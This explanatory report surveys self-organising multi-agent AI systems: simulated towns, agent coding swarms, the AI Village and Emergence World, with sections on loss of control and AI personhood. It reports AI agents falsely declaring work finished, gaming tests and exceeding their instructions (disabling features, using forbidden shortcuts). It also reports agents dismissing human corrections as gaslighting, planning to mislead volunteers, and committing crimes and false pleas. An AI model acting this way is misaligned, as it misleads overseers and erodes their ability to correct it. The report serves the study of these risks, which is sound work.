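# Self-organising multi-agent AI systems and the risks of autonomous AI societies

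## What self-organising AI agents are, and what an AI society would be

Self-organising AI agents are AI programs that decide among themselves who does which part of a job and what rules they will follow. In most software, a designer decides both in advance. Since 2023, researchers have put such agents into simulated towns and office-like teams, where they have taken up trades, passed on news and voted on taxes. An AI society is a lasting group of agents, conscious or not, that has its own roles, norms or institutions.

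People who rely on a group of agents need to know how it divides its work and whether they can still stop it. Two less immediate questions are whether such a group could make its values permanent and whether the law should ever treat its members as more than property.

### From one agent to a group

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can act over many steps towards a goal. By itself, the model only produces text, one small piece at a time, and then stops. Engineers wrap it in ordinary code called a harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model plus the harness.

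The harness first puts instructions and the task into the model's context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once. The model writes a reply, which may contain a request to use a tool, such as searching the web, running a program or sending a message. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the window, and the model continues. Memory is mostly stored in files. In the coding agents that *Memorix* (2026) describes, the harness loads files of standing rules in full before the loop starts, while ordinary files reach the model only if the agent opens them, so an agent can act without a fact it needs even when that fact is on disk.

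The idea of an agent is older than language models. The 2026 survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* builds on a definition by the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings, who describe an agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it to pursue goals. Unlike a fixed script, an agent changes what it does when its observations change.

Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system. Suppose the lift in a block of flats breaks down and the manager gives four agents the job of planning the repair. In a designed group, the manager's software assigns each agent one of four roles, which are diagnostician, parts buyer, scheduler and safety checker. In a self-organised group, the four agents are identical at the start and receive only the job and the order in which to take turns. The first reads the fault log and writes a diagnosis. The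 second sees the diagnosis and looks for a motor. The third books an engineer. The fourth finds little left to do, so it checks the plan against the safety rules or does nothing.

The turn-taking in this example is a coordination protocol, the rule that fixes who acts when and what each agent can see of the others' work. If all four agents choose at the same moment, without seeing one another's choices, two of them may order a motor while nobody books the engineer. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, calls structure from outside "exogenous" and structure from within "endogenous", and got the best results from combining a fixed order of turns with a free choice of roles. So a group described as self-organised usually has some design in it. Designed groups can also depart from their design. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of AgentVerse, a system with a scripted four-stage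 procedure, in which agents volunteered to help one another and conformed when their peers criticised them, though neither behaviour was in the script.

### Where the idea came from

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, began working with Seymour Papert in the early 1970s on a theory of the mind as a society. Much of the theory grew out of an attempt to make a machine build with children's blocks, using a robotic arm and a camera. Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes the mind as many simple, mindless processes that produce intelligence by interacting. Minsky used the word "agents" for these parts of a single mind, whereas today each agent in a group can hold a conversation and use a computer by itself. Both uses share the idea that a group can have abilities its members lack.

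Other researchers were meanwhile building simulated populations. Robert Axelrod showed in the 1980s that cooperation and norms could arise among self-interested agents. In Luc Steels's 1995 naming game, agents met in pairs and formed a shared vocabulary without anyone coordinating it. In 1996, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published a book on growing artificial societies from the bottom up. All these agents followed hand-written rules and had no knowledge of the world beyond them, so any order that appeared had to come from the rules and the agents' interactions.

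Language models changed that. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) put 25 agents into Smallville, a cartoon town similar to the video game The Sims, and ran them for two game days. Each agent began with a one-paragraph biography. A running log, the "memory stream", recorded in plain English what the agent saw and did. When the agent had to act, the software retrieved memories that were recent, important and relevant. The model periodically condensed memories into broader conclusions, which it used to plan what the agent would do.

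The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party. Two days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it. Five of the 12 invited agents came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments and four said they were interested but had never planned to go. The number of agents who knew about another agent's run for mayor grew from one to eight.

That is evidence that information can travel through such a group and that some agents will keep an appointment. But the agents in Smallville did not create any institutions, and the idea for the party came from outside. In the main test, 100 human judges ranked how believable the agents' interview answers were, which does not show how well the agents could run a town. Park and colleagues also noted that the model's training seemed to make the agents overly polite and cooperative.

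*Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, ran simulations of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft. In groups of 30, agents with the same personality and goal (to survive and create an efficient village) became farmers, miners, guards and blacksmiths within 20 minutes. Without the software module that let agents keep track of one another's intentions, the roles did not last.

In another experiment, 25 agents lived under a tax of 20% of their belongings. Three more agents campaigned for or against the tax, and another agent turned the group's complaints into amendments for a vote. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the vote cut the rate to between 5 and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments did not change. In a run with 500 agents, 20 "priests" spread Pastafarianism, a parody religion. The researchers counted any agent that used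 the word "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" in conversation as a convert, and the number of converts was still rising after two hours.

Altera supplied the tax law, the voting procedure and the religion. Its researchers also conceded that the agents lacked robust drives such as survival or curiosity, and that models trained on human writing cannot show how a society would invent democracy or money from nothing. Van Duijn and colleagues raise the same doubt about the agents' occupations, since farmers and guards are common in the models' training data and the agents may have recalled these roles instead of developing them. This doubt applies to nearly every experiment of this kind and makes them poor evidence about how institutions arise in general. They are better evidence about what groups of these particular models will do, because an agent acting as a guard builds fences whether it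 invented the role or recalled it.

Smallville lasted two game days and the Project Sid runs lasted a few hours at most, which is too short for an AI society in the full sense. Later simulations such as Emergence World, where agents make their own laws, are attempts at a fuller society.

### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent groups by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

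Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same thing, like the two agents that both order a motor for the lift. Hammond and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5, a model already old at the time, and trained one on the American convention for letting an ambulance pass (pull over to the right) and the other on the Indian one (pull over to the left). The models failed to clear the road in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 afterwards. The experiment is small, and its designers built the clash into it, but it isolates the problem well because each convention works among drivers who share it.

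Hammond and colleagues expected such failures to shrink as models got better at communicating, but the failures persisted as of January 2026. *CooperBench* (2026) assigned each agent in a pair a different coding feature to build, where one agent's work could interfere with the other's. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Stronger models have come out since, so it is unclear how large the gap is now.

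Conflict, in the report's broad sense, occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. Overfishing is a standard example. In a test called GovSim, groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the most advanced of 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. Rules may help in some conditions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write their own rules for the fishery. The share of runs in which all five survived rose by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to feed everyone.

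Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually at the expense of a third party. German petrol stations began adopting price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. In local markets with only two stations, adoption raised margins by 28%. The evidence of collusion is indirect, since economists inferred it from prices. If the inference is right, the algorithms learned to keep prices high without any station owner having to propose it. These programs were far simpler than today's agents.

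As AI improves, better communication between agents should reduce miscoordination. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because an agent that serves its owner more skilfully can also be better at overfishing or keeping prices up.

The report also discusses "emergent agency", where a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has. In February 2025, seventeen months before 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report, added in its summary, *New Report*, that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged.

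### Why safe agents need not make a safe group

Developers have mostly tested their models one at a time, checking for alignment, which means that a system acts according to the values and wishes of the person it works for. A group of aligned agents can still do harm. The people the agents work for may want incompatible things. Errors too small to matter in one agent may add up across many. Agents can also work together to complete a harmful task that each would refuse or fail at alone.

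The lift example shows another, more mundane route. Each of the four agents does its assigned part, and the safety checker checks the new motor, but no agent checks the brake because none was assigned to it. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies settings in which teams of individually aligned agents behave differently on safety from the same model working alone. Sticking to an assigned part can be sensible, since an agent that oversteps its instructions is also dangerous. Reviews by fellow agents and a shared group chat did not reliably restore the single agent's behaviour. The results suggest that agents need to know the whole system's safety goal and have the authority to act on it. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) gave agents roles in pursuit of a business goal, in a setup that was not designed to defeat the models' safety training, and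 found what its title states.

A sceptic can object that these agents were never properly aligned and that the group only exposed this. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but concedes that existing studies use different definitions of alignment and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. The theoretical claim is therefore less secure than it sounds. This changes little for a company about to deploy a team of agents, because its models will be imperfect anyway and good behaviour in a solo test is weak evidence of how the team will behave.

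### Loss of control and lock-in

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, redirect or stop an AI system or group of systems. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most discussions never explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control comes in degrees and at different levels, and that people can lose it without any AI gaining it.

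People can have control under one definition but not the other. Suppose the manager of the flats can switch off all four agents at any time, but after ten years of relying on them, no human in the building trade knows how to plan a lift repair. The manager still has control of the agents in the first sense but has lost much of it in the second. This report uses the first sense because it is easier to check, but an off switch gives people little control in the second sense if they depend too heavily on the agents to use it.

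Lock-in means that a set of values, rules or power relations becomes nearly impossible to change for a very long time. (Economists use the word for something milder, such as users being unable to leave a social network because their friends are on it.) Lock-in differs from loss of control, and either can happen without the other. People might lose control for a week and then regain it, with nothing locked in. A government in full control of its AI systems could use them to make its own rule permanent.

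### Moral status, legal personhood and citizenship

Public debate about "rights for AI" often conflates moral status, legal personhood and citizenship-like status. Moral status means mattering morally for one's own sake. On most views a dog has it, so kicking the dog wrongs the dog as well as its owner. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights or duties in law. A company has it and can own a building or face a lawsuit, though hardly anyone thinks a company suffers when it is dissolved. Citizenship-like status is membership of a political community, with some of its protections, duties and share in decisions. A tourist has moral status and legal personhood but no vote in the country they are visiting.

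Arguments about one of these do not settle the others. Companies are legal persons even though they feel nothing, so a lack of feeling does not by itself rule out legal personhood for AI. Nor does the possibility that machines might feel show that they should be legal persons, since the law can protect dogs from cruelty without making them legal persons. Moral status would be a reason for some kind of protection, but would not determine which kind, and the capacity to sign contracts would not be evidence of an inner life.

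### The ten cases

The ten cases run from what agents already do to what people might one day grant them. The first five cover teams of agents that assign their own roles; simulated towns and commons where agents make their own laws; agents that must earn money to keep running; Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, together with the claim that a closed AI society loses its safety training; and the OpenAI agents of July 2026. The next two are arguments that people could gradually lose control to an economy of agents, and that an AI society could make its values permanent. The last three concern the legal and political status of AI systems: legal personhood, from a European proposal of 2017 to American bans; a proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights to make humans safer; and the dispute over citizenship and the vote.

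This report draws on several kinds of evidence because no single kind covers the whole subject. Experiments show how a group of agents organises itself under known conditions, but most are short and use simplified environments. Systems in real use avoid those limits, but researchers don't control the conditions. Permanent values and votes for AI systems have no track record, so on those topics the report relies on arguments, statutes and proposals.

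## Agent teams that assign their own roles and divide up subsystems

Most large projects have parts that affect one another. A data centre, for instance, needs power, cooling and a scheduler that assigns jobs to computers, and moving a job to another hall moves its heat there too. A team of agents working on such a project has to decide which agent handles each part. In March 2026, Dochkina compared several ways of making that decision, using eight language models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. Engineers who build large teams of coding agents have tried similar ideas on real software, with mixed results.

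### Four ways to divide a job

Dochkina ran eight coordination protocols and reported detailed scores for four. Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, run a data centre, and on a hot evening the operator of the electricity grid asks the centre to use a fifth less power until midnight. (This is only an illustration. Dochkina's agents worked on written business and technical tasks and ran no equipment.)

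Under the Coordinator protocol, agent A reads the request and puts B in charge of power, C of cooling and D of scheduling. These three then work at the same time. This is quick, but it depends on A's plan. If A forgets to mention that D will postpone half the jobs, C will plan the cooling for a full load.

Under Sequential, the agents act in a fixed order, and each sees the finished work of those before it. A takes on the power supply and works out how much the batteries can provide. B reads A's figures, takes on scheduling and postpones enough jobs to make up the difference. C sees that the computers will give off less heat and turns the cooling down. D can check the plan, or abstain if it has nothing to add. The drawback is that this takes longer, because each agent has to wait for the one before it.

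Broadcast has two rounds. In the first, all four agents announce the role they intend to take. For example, A and B might both announce power, while C announces cooling and D announces scheduling. In the second round, each agent makes its final choice knowing what the others announced. A and B both notice the clash, but if both switch to scheduling, no agent manages power.

Under Shared, the agents can look up the roles they took in earlier tasks, and then all choose at once without announcing anything. If nobody looked after cooling last time, all four may pick it.

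| Protocol | Who picks the roles | What an agent sees before it acts | Calls to the model for N agents | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent | Its assignment | N + 1 | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent in turn | Finished work of earlier agents | N | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All agents at once, after announcing | The others' intentions | 2N | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents at once | Roles from earlier tasks | N | 0.503 |

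The scores come from a pilot with eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. A separate language model gave each solution marks from 1 to 4 each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Dochkina divided the total by 16, so the scale runs from 0.25 to 1.

### What Dochkina found

Sequential beat Shared by 44% in the pilot and Coordinator by 13%. In a later test on tasks with several dependent phases, 16 agents running on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.875 with Sequential and 0.767 with Coordinator. Switching from Coordinator to Sequential also raised the scores of two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, by about 12% each.

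Dochkina argues that finished work is the most useful thing an agent can see, because intentions may change, old records may not fit the new task, and a coordinator's plan is limited by one agent's judgement. Dochkina compares this to a sports draft, where each club picks a player knowing every earlier pick.

The agents rarely settled into permanent roles. Groups of eight used 5,006 different role names during the experiment, and groups of 64 used 5,010. But an agent can give the same work a new name, so these counts do not show that the agents did thousands of different kinds of work.

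In groups of 256, about 45% of the agents did nothing. These runs used GPT-4.1-mini on the easiest tasks, where groups of 64 had already scored 0.964 and groups of 256 scored 0.967. Staying out was sensible because there was little left to improve. Dochkina treats this idleness as a way for the group to save money, but going from 64 to 256 agents still multiplied the cost by 4.6.

Weaker models did not always benefit from choosing their own roles. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude scored 0.594 when its agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed. GLM-5 scored lower with chosen roles (0.519) than with fixed ones (0.574). Dochkina infers that self-organisation only works above some threshold of ability. Yet GLM-5 also gained from Sequential, as did the even smaller model in the pilot. If there is a threshold, it seems to apply when agents have more freedom than Sequential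 allows.

### Problems with the evidence

Dochkina wrote the paper alone, designed the tasks for the experiment and relied entirely on language models as judges. Such judges can favour long answers. This could affect the comparison, because a chain of agents adding to one another's work may well write more than a group working in parallel. Dochkina acknowledges the risk and plans to have people mark a sample of the answers.

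The scores also vary widely between set-ups. When 32 agents worked in arrangements Dochkina had fixed in advance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971, although most people would rank Claude higher. Dochkina takes Claude's low score as a sign that strong models perform worse under rigid structures. But the group size and the tasks changed too, so the comparison can't show that rigidity was the cause.

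Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports 25,000 task runs, but its table of experiments adds up to 20,810. The text describes the smaller number as "unique configurations", whereas the table counts tasks. In one experiment, the text says that 38 of 60 inactive agents withdrew by choice, but a caption gives the share as 38%. Neither discrepancy changes the main comparison, which rests on 120 tasks per model, but both are reasons to wait for the data and code that Dochkina has promised.

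A more basic problem is that Sequential differs from Coordinator in two ways. Its agents choose their own roles, and they also see finished work. None of the four protocols combines a fixed order with assigned roles. Perhaps a coordinator that assigned roles and then let the agents work in turn would do just as well, in which case the gain would not come from dropping hierarchy. The experiment is stronger evidence for letting agents see each other's results than for letting them pick their own roles.

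### Other tests of free teams

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared teams that differed only in whether a manager agent could order other agents to redo their work. Both kinds of team used the same five roles, models and data to write reports on the same 43 laptops. When the manager lacked this power, the reports were clearer and scored slightly higher for usefulness (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5). The manager's orders also raised the use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, by 51.5%.

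The first drafts were equally good, but revision made the managed teams' work worse. Their finished reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could", apparently because the writers responded to criticism by making less definite claims. The difference in scores is small, though, and the judges were the same five models that had written the reports. The result is evidence against a manager that keeps sending work back, but it doesn't show whether agents should choose their roles, because every agent had a fixed role in both versions.

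Open discussion among equals can leave a team performing worse than its best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of their best member. Telling them who the expert was did not close the gap, although human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The agents tended to compromise between good and bad answers, and larger teams did so more. The same tendency meant that an agent instructed to sabotage the team did little harm.

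Pappu and colleagues' teams had to agree on an answer, whereas Dochkina's divided up a job, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Pappu and colleagues compared each team with a single agent, while Dochkina compared teams only with other teams. Dochkina's comparison can therefore show which protocol works best for a team, but not whether the task needs a team.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents on six kinds of practical task, giving both the same computing budget. The best team result was 80.8% above the single agent, on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts and a central agent coordinated them. The worst was 70% below, on planning in a game where each step depended on the one before. Errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked in isolation and about fourfold when a central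 agent checked their work. The data centre's evening looks more like the planning game than the financial analysis, because each decision about jobs changes the heat and the power. Separate agents could easily make the combined plan worse if no one checked it.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

A compiler turns the code programmers write into instructions a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

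No agent was in charge. Each agent claimed a task by putting a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software, which combines changes from many programmers, forced the second to pick another. The agent did the work, merged in the others' changes, added its own and deleted the task file. Then a fresh copy of Claude took its place and looked for the next task. The agents could not chat with each other, so they left notes and progress reports in the project's files.

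This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so they made no more progress than one agent would have.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files and leaving a random selection to the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be somewhere in that selection. This let different agents find different bugs. The agents had been able to share out the work only while it came in separate pieces, and once it no longer did, a human had to divide it for them.

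The agents chose most of their tasks, but Carlini created several of the specialist roles. One agent removed duplicate code, others worked on speed or documentation, and another criticised the design.

After two weeks and just under $20,000, the team had written a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux for three processor families and pass 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off, and towards the end, new features often broke old ones.

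Chris Lattner, a veteran compiler engineer, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. The code followed textbook designs competently and contained nothing new, and some choices seemed to aim at passing the tests instead of handling C programs in general. That fits the way the team worked, since the agents had no manager to set priorities and took their direction from the tests. Carlini put most of his effort into making those tests good.

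### Why Cursor went back to hierarchy

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, began with an arrangement much like Carlini's. Its engineer Wilson Lin gave agents equal status and a shared file for claiming tasks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) reports that agents held locks on the file for too long or forgot to release them, which slowed 20 agents to the output of two or three. Lin then removed the locks. This reduced the waiting, but the agents made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for anything hard.

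Equal agents coped with Carlini's compiler but failed in Cursor's experiment, possibly because Carlini's agents each locked a single task, while Cursor's all queued for one file. Carlini also had a long list of failing tests, which gave the agents obvious next steps. The models differed as well, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

In a second post, Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, went through the structures that came next:

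- A planner wrote a plan, a lead agent carried it out with a team of workers, and a judge decided whether to go round again. The slowest worker held everyone up.
- The lead agent took over the planning too. It had too many duties, and began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished when it was not.
- A top planner took responsibility for the whole project and wrote no code. It could hand a section to a subplanner, which could divide that section again. Workers each did one task without talking to other workers, and reported to the planner that had asked for it.

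Lin kept the last of these. Cursor had also tried an "integrator" agent that checked every change, but hundreds of workers had to queue for it, so Lin removed it.

In this design, a person fixes the kinds of role and the agents decide the boundaries between subsystems. Dochkina recommends almost the opposite, with a person fixing the order of work and the agents inventing the roles. In Cursor's project, which was far larger than Dochkina's written tasks, agents left the hardest work undone when they had equal status, though this was not a controlled comparison either.

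The agents ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview about the browser, that around 2,000 agents were working at once at the peak. Some of their decisions surprised Lin. One agent switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because the part that would run it was unfinished. Others used existing software for parts of the browser that they were supposed to write from scratch; Lin's instructions had not ruled this out. Once a run had started, Lin could stop it but not redirect it.

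Two days after Cursor's announcement, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that none of the last 100 saved versions of the code compiled cleanly. Lin later explained that insisting on error-free code at every step had slowed the system down, so Cursor tolerated a small and steady number of errors. The critic was right about the published versions but wrong to suspect that the browser had never worked, since it loaded Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly, in the interview.

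The same critic then built a simple browser with a single agent in three days. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) notes that it had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's. The two browsers differ in scope, but the contrast is a reason not to judge a team of agents by how much code it writes.

Cursor's next test had a clearer measure of success. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes how Cursor told an old and a new version of its agent system to rebuild SQLite, a common database program, from the 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code or the internet, and did not know which tests Cursor would use to grade them. After four hours, the new version passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Every run of the new version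 eventually passed them all.

The old version failed partly because each planner did not know what the other planners were doing. In one run they created three packages for the same database language. That run made 68,000 changes in its first two hours and had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits when Cursor paused it. The new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours with the same model. Cursor now required planners to make sure that no question was decided in two sections, and to record their decisions in shared documents. A neutral agent settled conflicting edits. The agents also kept a short guide for later agents.

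Cursor was testing its own product and changed many things at once, so the results can't be attributed to any single rule. Work on this scale was also unusual. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of agents in commercial use took no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. Models have improved a lot since then, but running agents for a week without supervision was still experimental in mid-2026.

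### Specialists that nobody appointed

Lin designed Cursor's planners and workers, but in some more recent systems specialists have appeared without anyone designing them. *Agensh* (September 2026) ran up to 1,024 coding agents with identical instructions apart from an identification number. It reports that groups of eight agreed on how their separate parts should connect, specialists emerged in groups of 128, and at 1,024 several agents shared one specialism. These findings are based on interpreting the agents' records afterwards, and they don't establish how much of the team's performance came from specialising.

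Training can also change how a team divides its work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) rewarded a model for the results of a whole group and let it "hire" copies of itself into different roles. On software projects, the share of builders fell by 25.8 percentage points, while the shares of checkers and leaders rose by 13.5 and 11.5 points. Most of these shifts also appeared on tasks held out of training.

A team that is free to choose its structure may choose a hierarchy. Dochkina saw a mild form of this, with longer chains of dependence between agents on harder tasks. Leaders also emerged among OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A leader that nobody appointed is harder for an overseer to deal with than an appointed one, because the overseer first has to find out which agent it is.

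### The AI Village

In the AI Village, agents work on open-ended goals in public. The research initiative AI Digest gives each agent a computer, a memory file, email and access to a group chat. The project started with four agents working two hours a day. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that by 2026 it had 27 working eight hours a day. Kozobarich calls it a field site rather than a controlled experiment. The goals and models keep changing, and the organisers sometimes intervene, so the project can show that a failure happens but not how often.

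Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes how agents sorted themselves into roles when they had to run an experiment on human volunteers. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the survey and analysed the answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the participants. OpenAI's o3 spent most of its time recording software bugs that did not exist, with GPT-5 helping, and Grok 4 gave up and played a game. The agents recruited 39 people, but their survey left out the experimental condition that the study was supposed to test. Earlier, the organisers had to intervene because the agents' plans would have misled volunteers with promises of money and ethics approval.

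These models were from mid-2025, and current ones would probably remember the condition. Their division of labour is more instructive than the mistake. Roles formed without anyone assigning them, but some were useless, and the group had no way to move an agent from an imaginary problem to a real one.

In other Village failures, the agents disregarded corrections from people. They once spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated, and when people told them it didn't exist, they decided that the people were gaslighting them. In a game about finding saboteurs, they voted out an agent that had in fact suffered a technical fault. An organiser explained the fault the next day, but they let the vote stand. The organisers could still have switched the Village off at any time, but the agents no longer treated their word as final on questions of fact. Kozobarich doubts that better models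 alone will solve this, since shared records and agreement among agents can outweigh a correction even when each agent is competent.

### Which decisions stay with people

Dochkina proposes dividing authority between people and agents into three rings. The innermost holds the group's mission, its values and the agents' right to abstain, and only people may change it. The second holds standards, such as how to measure and audit the work. Agents may propose changes to these standards, but people must approve them. In the outer ring, agents may adjust coordination details, including batch sizes and thresholds, and test which settings work best. Dochkina has not yet tried the framework on a working system.

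In the data centre, people would decide that patients' records must stay available during a power cut. Agents could propose a new way of measuring wasted energy, and could decide for themselves how many jobs to move at once. But why and how are hard to separate. The temperature at which an agent alerts the staff is a threshold, so it belongs in the outer ring. If the agents raise it to avoid false alarms, they also decide when people find out that a hall is overheating. Similarly, choosing a piece of existing software for Cursor's browser looked like a technical detail but undercut the aim of building from scratch.

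The idea that people set goals and machines manage the details is older than language models. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), by Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM, proposed computer systems that would configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves according to goals set by human administrators. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. Each part of the system would have a manager program that monitored it, analysed the results, planned a response and carried it out. The managers would also negotiate with one another, so some of the system's behaviour would come from their interaction.

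A conventional cooling manager of this kind has a limited set of controls and cannot take over job scheduling. A language-model agent with general tools can, and that flexibility makes Dochkina's free choice of roles possible. It also makes a written division of authority weaker than it looks. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) assumes that a large population of agents will acquire an organisation whether or not anyone designs one, and argues for designing its roles, reviews and resource allocation explicitly. Even a good design needs enforcement. If an agent has permission to edit the file that contains the mission, reserving the innermost ring for people is only a request to the agents. The reliable way to reserve it is to withhold that permission in software the agents cannot change.

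## Simulated towns and commons where agents make their own laws

Dochkina would let only people change a group's mission and values. Several experiments in 2026 gave agents much more power. In Emergence World, ten agents in a simulated town could amend their constitution and vote one another out of existence. In GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents sharing a lake wrote laws as short computer programs, which the simulation then carried out. Both experiments show what agents do with such powers, but only the second compares groups that can make laws with groups that can't.

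### How Emergence World works

Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents for businesses, ran the first experiment in spring 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of one town, each with ten agents and meant to run for 15 days, far longer than Smallville or Project Sid. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. All five towns had the same map, ten jobs, starting money and rules.

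Each agent has three kinds of memory: a log of events, a diary of summaries, and a record of its relationships with other agents. The first two resemble the memories of the agents in Smallville. The third stores labels for the other agents, such as "rival" or "best friend", and how much it trusts each one. An agent can therefore hold a grudge for days without searching the log for the reason.

The agents act through more than 120 tools, many of which work only in one place. An agent has to walk to the town hall to vote, to the library to do research and to the police station to file a complaint. The software enforces these restrictions, so an agent can't get around them by arguing.

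Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. To recharge, it must go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Every agent starts with three credits. At regular intervals the agents present their recent achievements at a landmark called the Victory Arch and vote on who deserves a grant of credits. Agents can also give credits away, beg for them or steal them.

Any agent can put a proposal to the vote. It passes once 70% of the agents support it, and the proposer counts as a supporter, so a town of ten needs six more votes. Another language model, the administrator, then carries out the decision. It can add an article to the constitution, register a new tool the agents have programmed, change a simulation setting, or create or delete an agent. The towns began with a five-article constitution. Under the first article, the constitution is never final, and under the second,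 agents must take part in votes and use their own judgement.

### Five outcomes

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed false pleas of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (after about four days) | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (within seven days) | 0 | 0 |
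| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | 7 |

The crime totals come from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and most of the other figures come from the paper by Akkil and colleagues.

On the first day, agents in the all-Claude town, which Fortune (2026) called the most socially stable, passed a tax on inactive agents, a rule that public research claims must be testable and a scheme for scoring reputations. By the end they had made 58 proposals and cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour.

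The Gemini agents also wrote laws, but they were more selective, rejecting 27% of their 26 proposals, according to Gizmodo. Yet Verdict reported that they committed crimes, including 111 arsons, at a steady rate until the last day. They also told one another elaborate stories that had no basis in the town's records, so Akkil and colleagues labelled the town "shared hallucination".

In the Grok town, fighting broke out within hours. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, and Anchor hit back within the same minute. By the end of the first day, five agents had committed violations, and in about four days all ten were dead. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes per day, but the Gemini town lost no agents. An agent in Emergence World dies only if it runs out of energy or the others vote to delete it, so the crime rate alone does not explain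 the difference.

The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but a low crime count can reflect low activity. They made two proposals, cast no votes, failed to maintain their energy and died within a week.

In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off. The company reports that it levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but the deaths are a simpler explanation. The survivors voted to create a new agent called Lux and wrote it a welcome letter. The administrator marked the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared, so none of the five towns gained a member.

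### What counted as a crime

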